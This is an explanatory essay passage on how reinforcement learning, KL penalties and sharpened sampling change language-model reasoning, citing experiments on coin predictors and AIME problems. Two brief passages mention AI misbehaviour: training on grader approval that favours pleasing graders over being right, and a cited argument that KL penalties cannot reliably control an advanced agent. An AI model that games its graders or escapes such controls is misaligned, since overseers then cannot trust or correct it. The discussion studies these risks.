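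Suppose the first ten flips give six heads and four tails. A predictor that starts with the two coins equally likely should give a 94% probability to the 80% coin, and a 76% chance of heads on the next flip. A predictor that starts with every bias equally likely gives heads a 58% chance. The user can't correct this with a prompt, because no sequence of flips would leave the second predictor with only those two biases as possibilities. Mostly heads makes a high bias likely, mostly tails makes a low one likely, and an even mixture makes a bias near 50% likely, which neither coin has.

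The experiments supported this. Genewein and colleagues even replaced the prompt's tokens with freely chosen vectors. This had worked perfectly when the target was a single coin, but with two coins, no prompt of 6 or 25 items reached the best possible predictions. Retraining all the parameters did, and so did LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of additions to the parameters.

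Both coins were in the original mixture, so a missing author didn't cause the failure. Prompts usually narrow a model's beliefs, but this task required rearranging them. A second kind of failure occurs when the task needs behaviour unlike anything in the mixture. Asking for unprecedented mathematics is closer to this second case.

How strict these limits are depends on the mixture. Genewein and colleagues show that an idealised predictor whose mixture includes every computable process can be brought close to any computable behaviour with a long enough prompt. That prompt may have to be very long, and it is not known whether a short one would do. Changing the parameters also has limits, because it can require examples that don't exist. In the coin example, the researchers retrained their networks on 256,000 sequences of the desired kind, but no such data exists for proofs that no one has found.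 Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to score the model's own attempts.

### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates texts, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. If only the reward counted, the best model would produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers often prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

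average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model gives each text *x* the probability

P_new(*x*) = P_original(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *r*(*x*) is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(*r*(*x*)/β) as the strength of the evidence. To see why it is the best, substitute it into the quantity being maximised. What remains is a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and this distribution, which is greatest when the two are the same.

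For example, suppose a model's proofs are valid 26% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. With β = 1, the best new model writes valid proofs 49% of the time, and with β = 0.2, 98%. As β approaches zero, it writes only valid proofs, with the same relative probabilities as in the original model. A user would get the same result by sampling from the original model and discarding the invalid proofs.

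Rewarding a model when its proofs pass a proof checker conditions it on better evidence than a prompt can offer, because the checker tests the proof itself, whereas a prompt can only include the statement that a valid proof follows. If people or another model assign the reward instead, it becomes an observation conditional again. Training then shifts weight to authors who tend to win approval, some of whom are better at pleasing graders than at being right.

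The equivalence describes the best possible result of training, which real training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in practice, the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

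A more serious problem arises when the reward is wrong for some rare kind of text. The factor e^(*r*(*x*)/β) grows so fast that a text a million times less likely than an ordinary one becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by about 14β. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. Such a predictor can't be certain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives strange behaviour enough probability to keep the penalty small. They say today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though they found signs of something related when they trained a language model.

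The formula also treats each text separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one problem can therefore change how the model approaches another, in ways that the reward did not select for. This is relevant to whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things it could not do before.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better answers more frequent, a different way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescaling, which favours texts to which the base model already gives high probability. In Korbak's formula, the result is the best model for a reward equal to the text's log probability under the base model, with β = 1/3, so the method uses no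 information from outside the model.

Sharpening whole texts differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a model that starts to plan 40% of the time and to guess 60% of the time. If planning always leads to the same answer and guessing leads to one of three answers equally often, each guessed text has a probability of 20%, half that of the planned one. Sharpening whole texts therefore gives planning 84% of the weight. The corresponding low temperature gives planning only 16%, because it sharpens the first step separately, where guessing is more likely.

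Computing the sharpened probabilities directly would require summing over every possible text, which is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their method generates a block of text, picks a random earlier point, and regenerates everything after it. It then keeps either the new version or the old one at random, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each. It makes ten such attempts before moving on to the next block. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

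These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programs (HumanEval) and PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

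An untrained sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming. Low temperature alone produced most of the gain, which suggests that the ordinary base model got many answers wrong because of random errors.

The result doesn't carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a more difficult contest. On the 2024 problems, sharpened sampling solved 9.6%, compared with 16.7% when the model always picked its most probable token and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. It did slightly better on the 2025 problems but only matched picking the most probable token. Long answers seem to be part of the problem, because sharpened sampling nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached a final answer. Whole-text sharpening also can't favour a correct answer to which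 the model gives a low probability, and such answers are more common on hard problems.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Zhang and colleagues then looked for which parts of the trained model's behaviour explained its advantage. Across 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on a single try and the trained model solved 19.3%. The trained model almost always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", so the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and continue by itself. In another condition, they ran both models together and let the base model write, except that they used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's.

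| Condition | Solved on one try | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same, with the base model's own favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word recovered a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, more than most expert personas have achieved. According to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, the word is an opening from Qwen3's training data. It doesn't describe the writer as skilled, but it probably implies a document in which someone works through a problem at length. This part of reinforcement learning therefore looks very much like choosing a better latent author.

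Most of the gain came from later choices, which are harder to classify. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but that is about 250 in an average answer. These could be reminders to check the work or carry mathematical skill that the base model lacks. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't have the same benefit.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that steering can remind a base model to use reasoning skills it already has. They sorted the sentences of reasoning models into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking, and trained one steering vector for each kind. The base model wrote the answer, and where its next token differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add. For four models trained by reinforcement learning,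 this closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems, while steering only 5–12% of tokens. So few vectors can't hold the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base models must already have been able to do most of the steps. But the reasoning model was still needed to determine when to use each step, and knowing when to check a result may be a large part of mathematical ability.

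The same method recovered only 11% for models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, even though those models scored about as well. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model teaches new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly organises existing ones. Two other studies are consistent with the claim about reinforcement learning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports earlier work in which training only steering vectors matched full training for reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a vector in a base model that made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack. The vector did not make the base model backtrack, so training had changed how the network uses something it already represented.

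### Old ability or new

The main evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new comes from giving models many tries at each problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models caught up with trained ones when a problem counted as solved if any try was right. Karan and Du cite two other 2025 studies in which base models did better than trained ones by this measure. Training seems to have made good answers more common and other answers rarer, including some unusual correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in their own experiments. With 256 tries, their trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, and the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%.

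Results from many tries need some caution. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. And since a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, it can produce any text given enough tries. A proof that would turn up once in a billion billion samples is not an ability in any useful sense, so the dispute is about how many samples to allow.

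The other side argues that the usual training method makes the result inevitable. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours the successful ones, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and makes 16 attempts, will learn nothing from it 98% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and claims that a curriculum can take a model past the limit. The idea is plausible, because practice on easier problems can make a useful step more frequent on harder ones too, until the model occasionally solves one and can learn from it. After enough rounds, the model may solve problems that the original would practically never have solved, even if each round only reweighted what the model could already do.

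Both sides can therefore be right about different amounts of training. A short training run on a small model seems mostly to select and organise existing abilities. Longer training with well-chosen problems may build new ones, though most of the detailed experiments used models too small to settle the question.

The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle it either. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) notes that the best reasoning models are typically base models with extensive reinforcement learning. Heavily trained systems produced the new proofs, and nobody has reported how often their base models would have found the same proofs if prompted with the same problems and sampled without further training.
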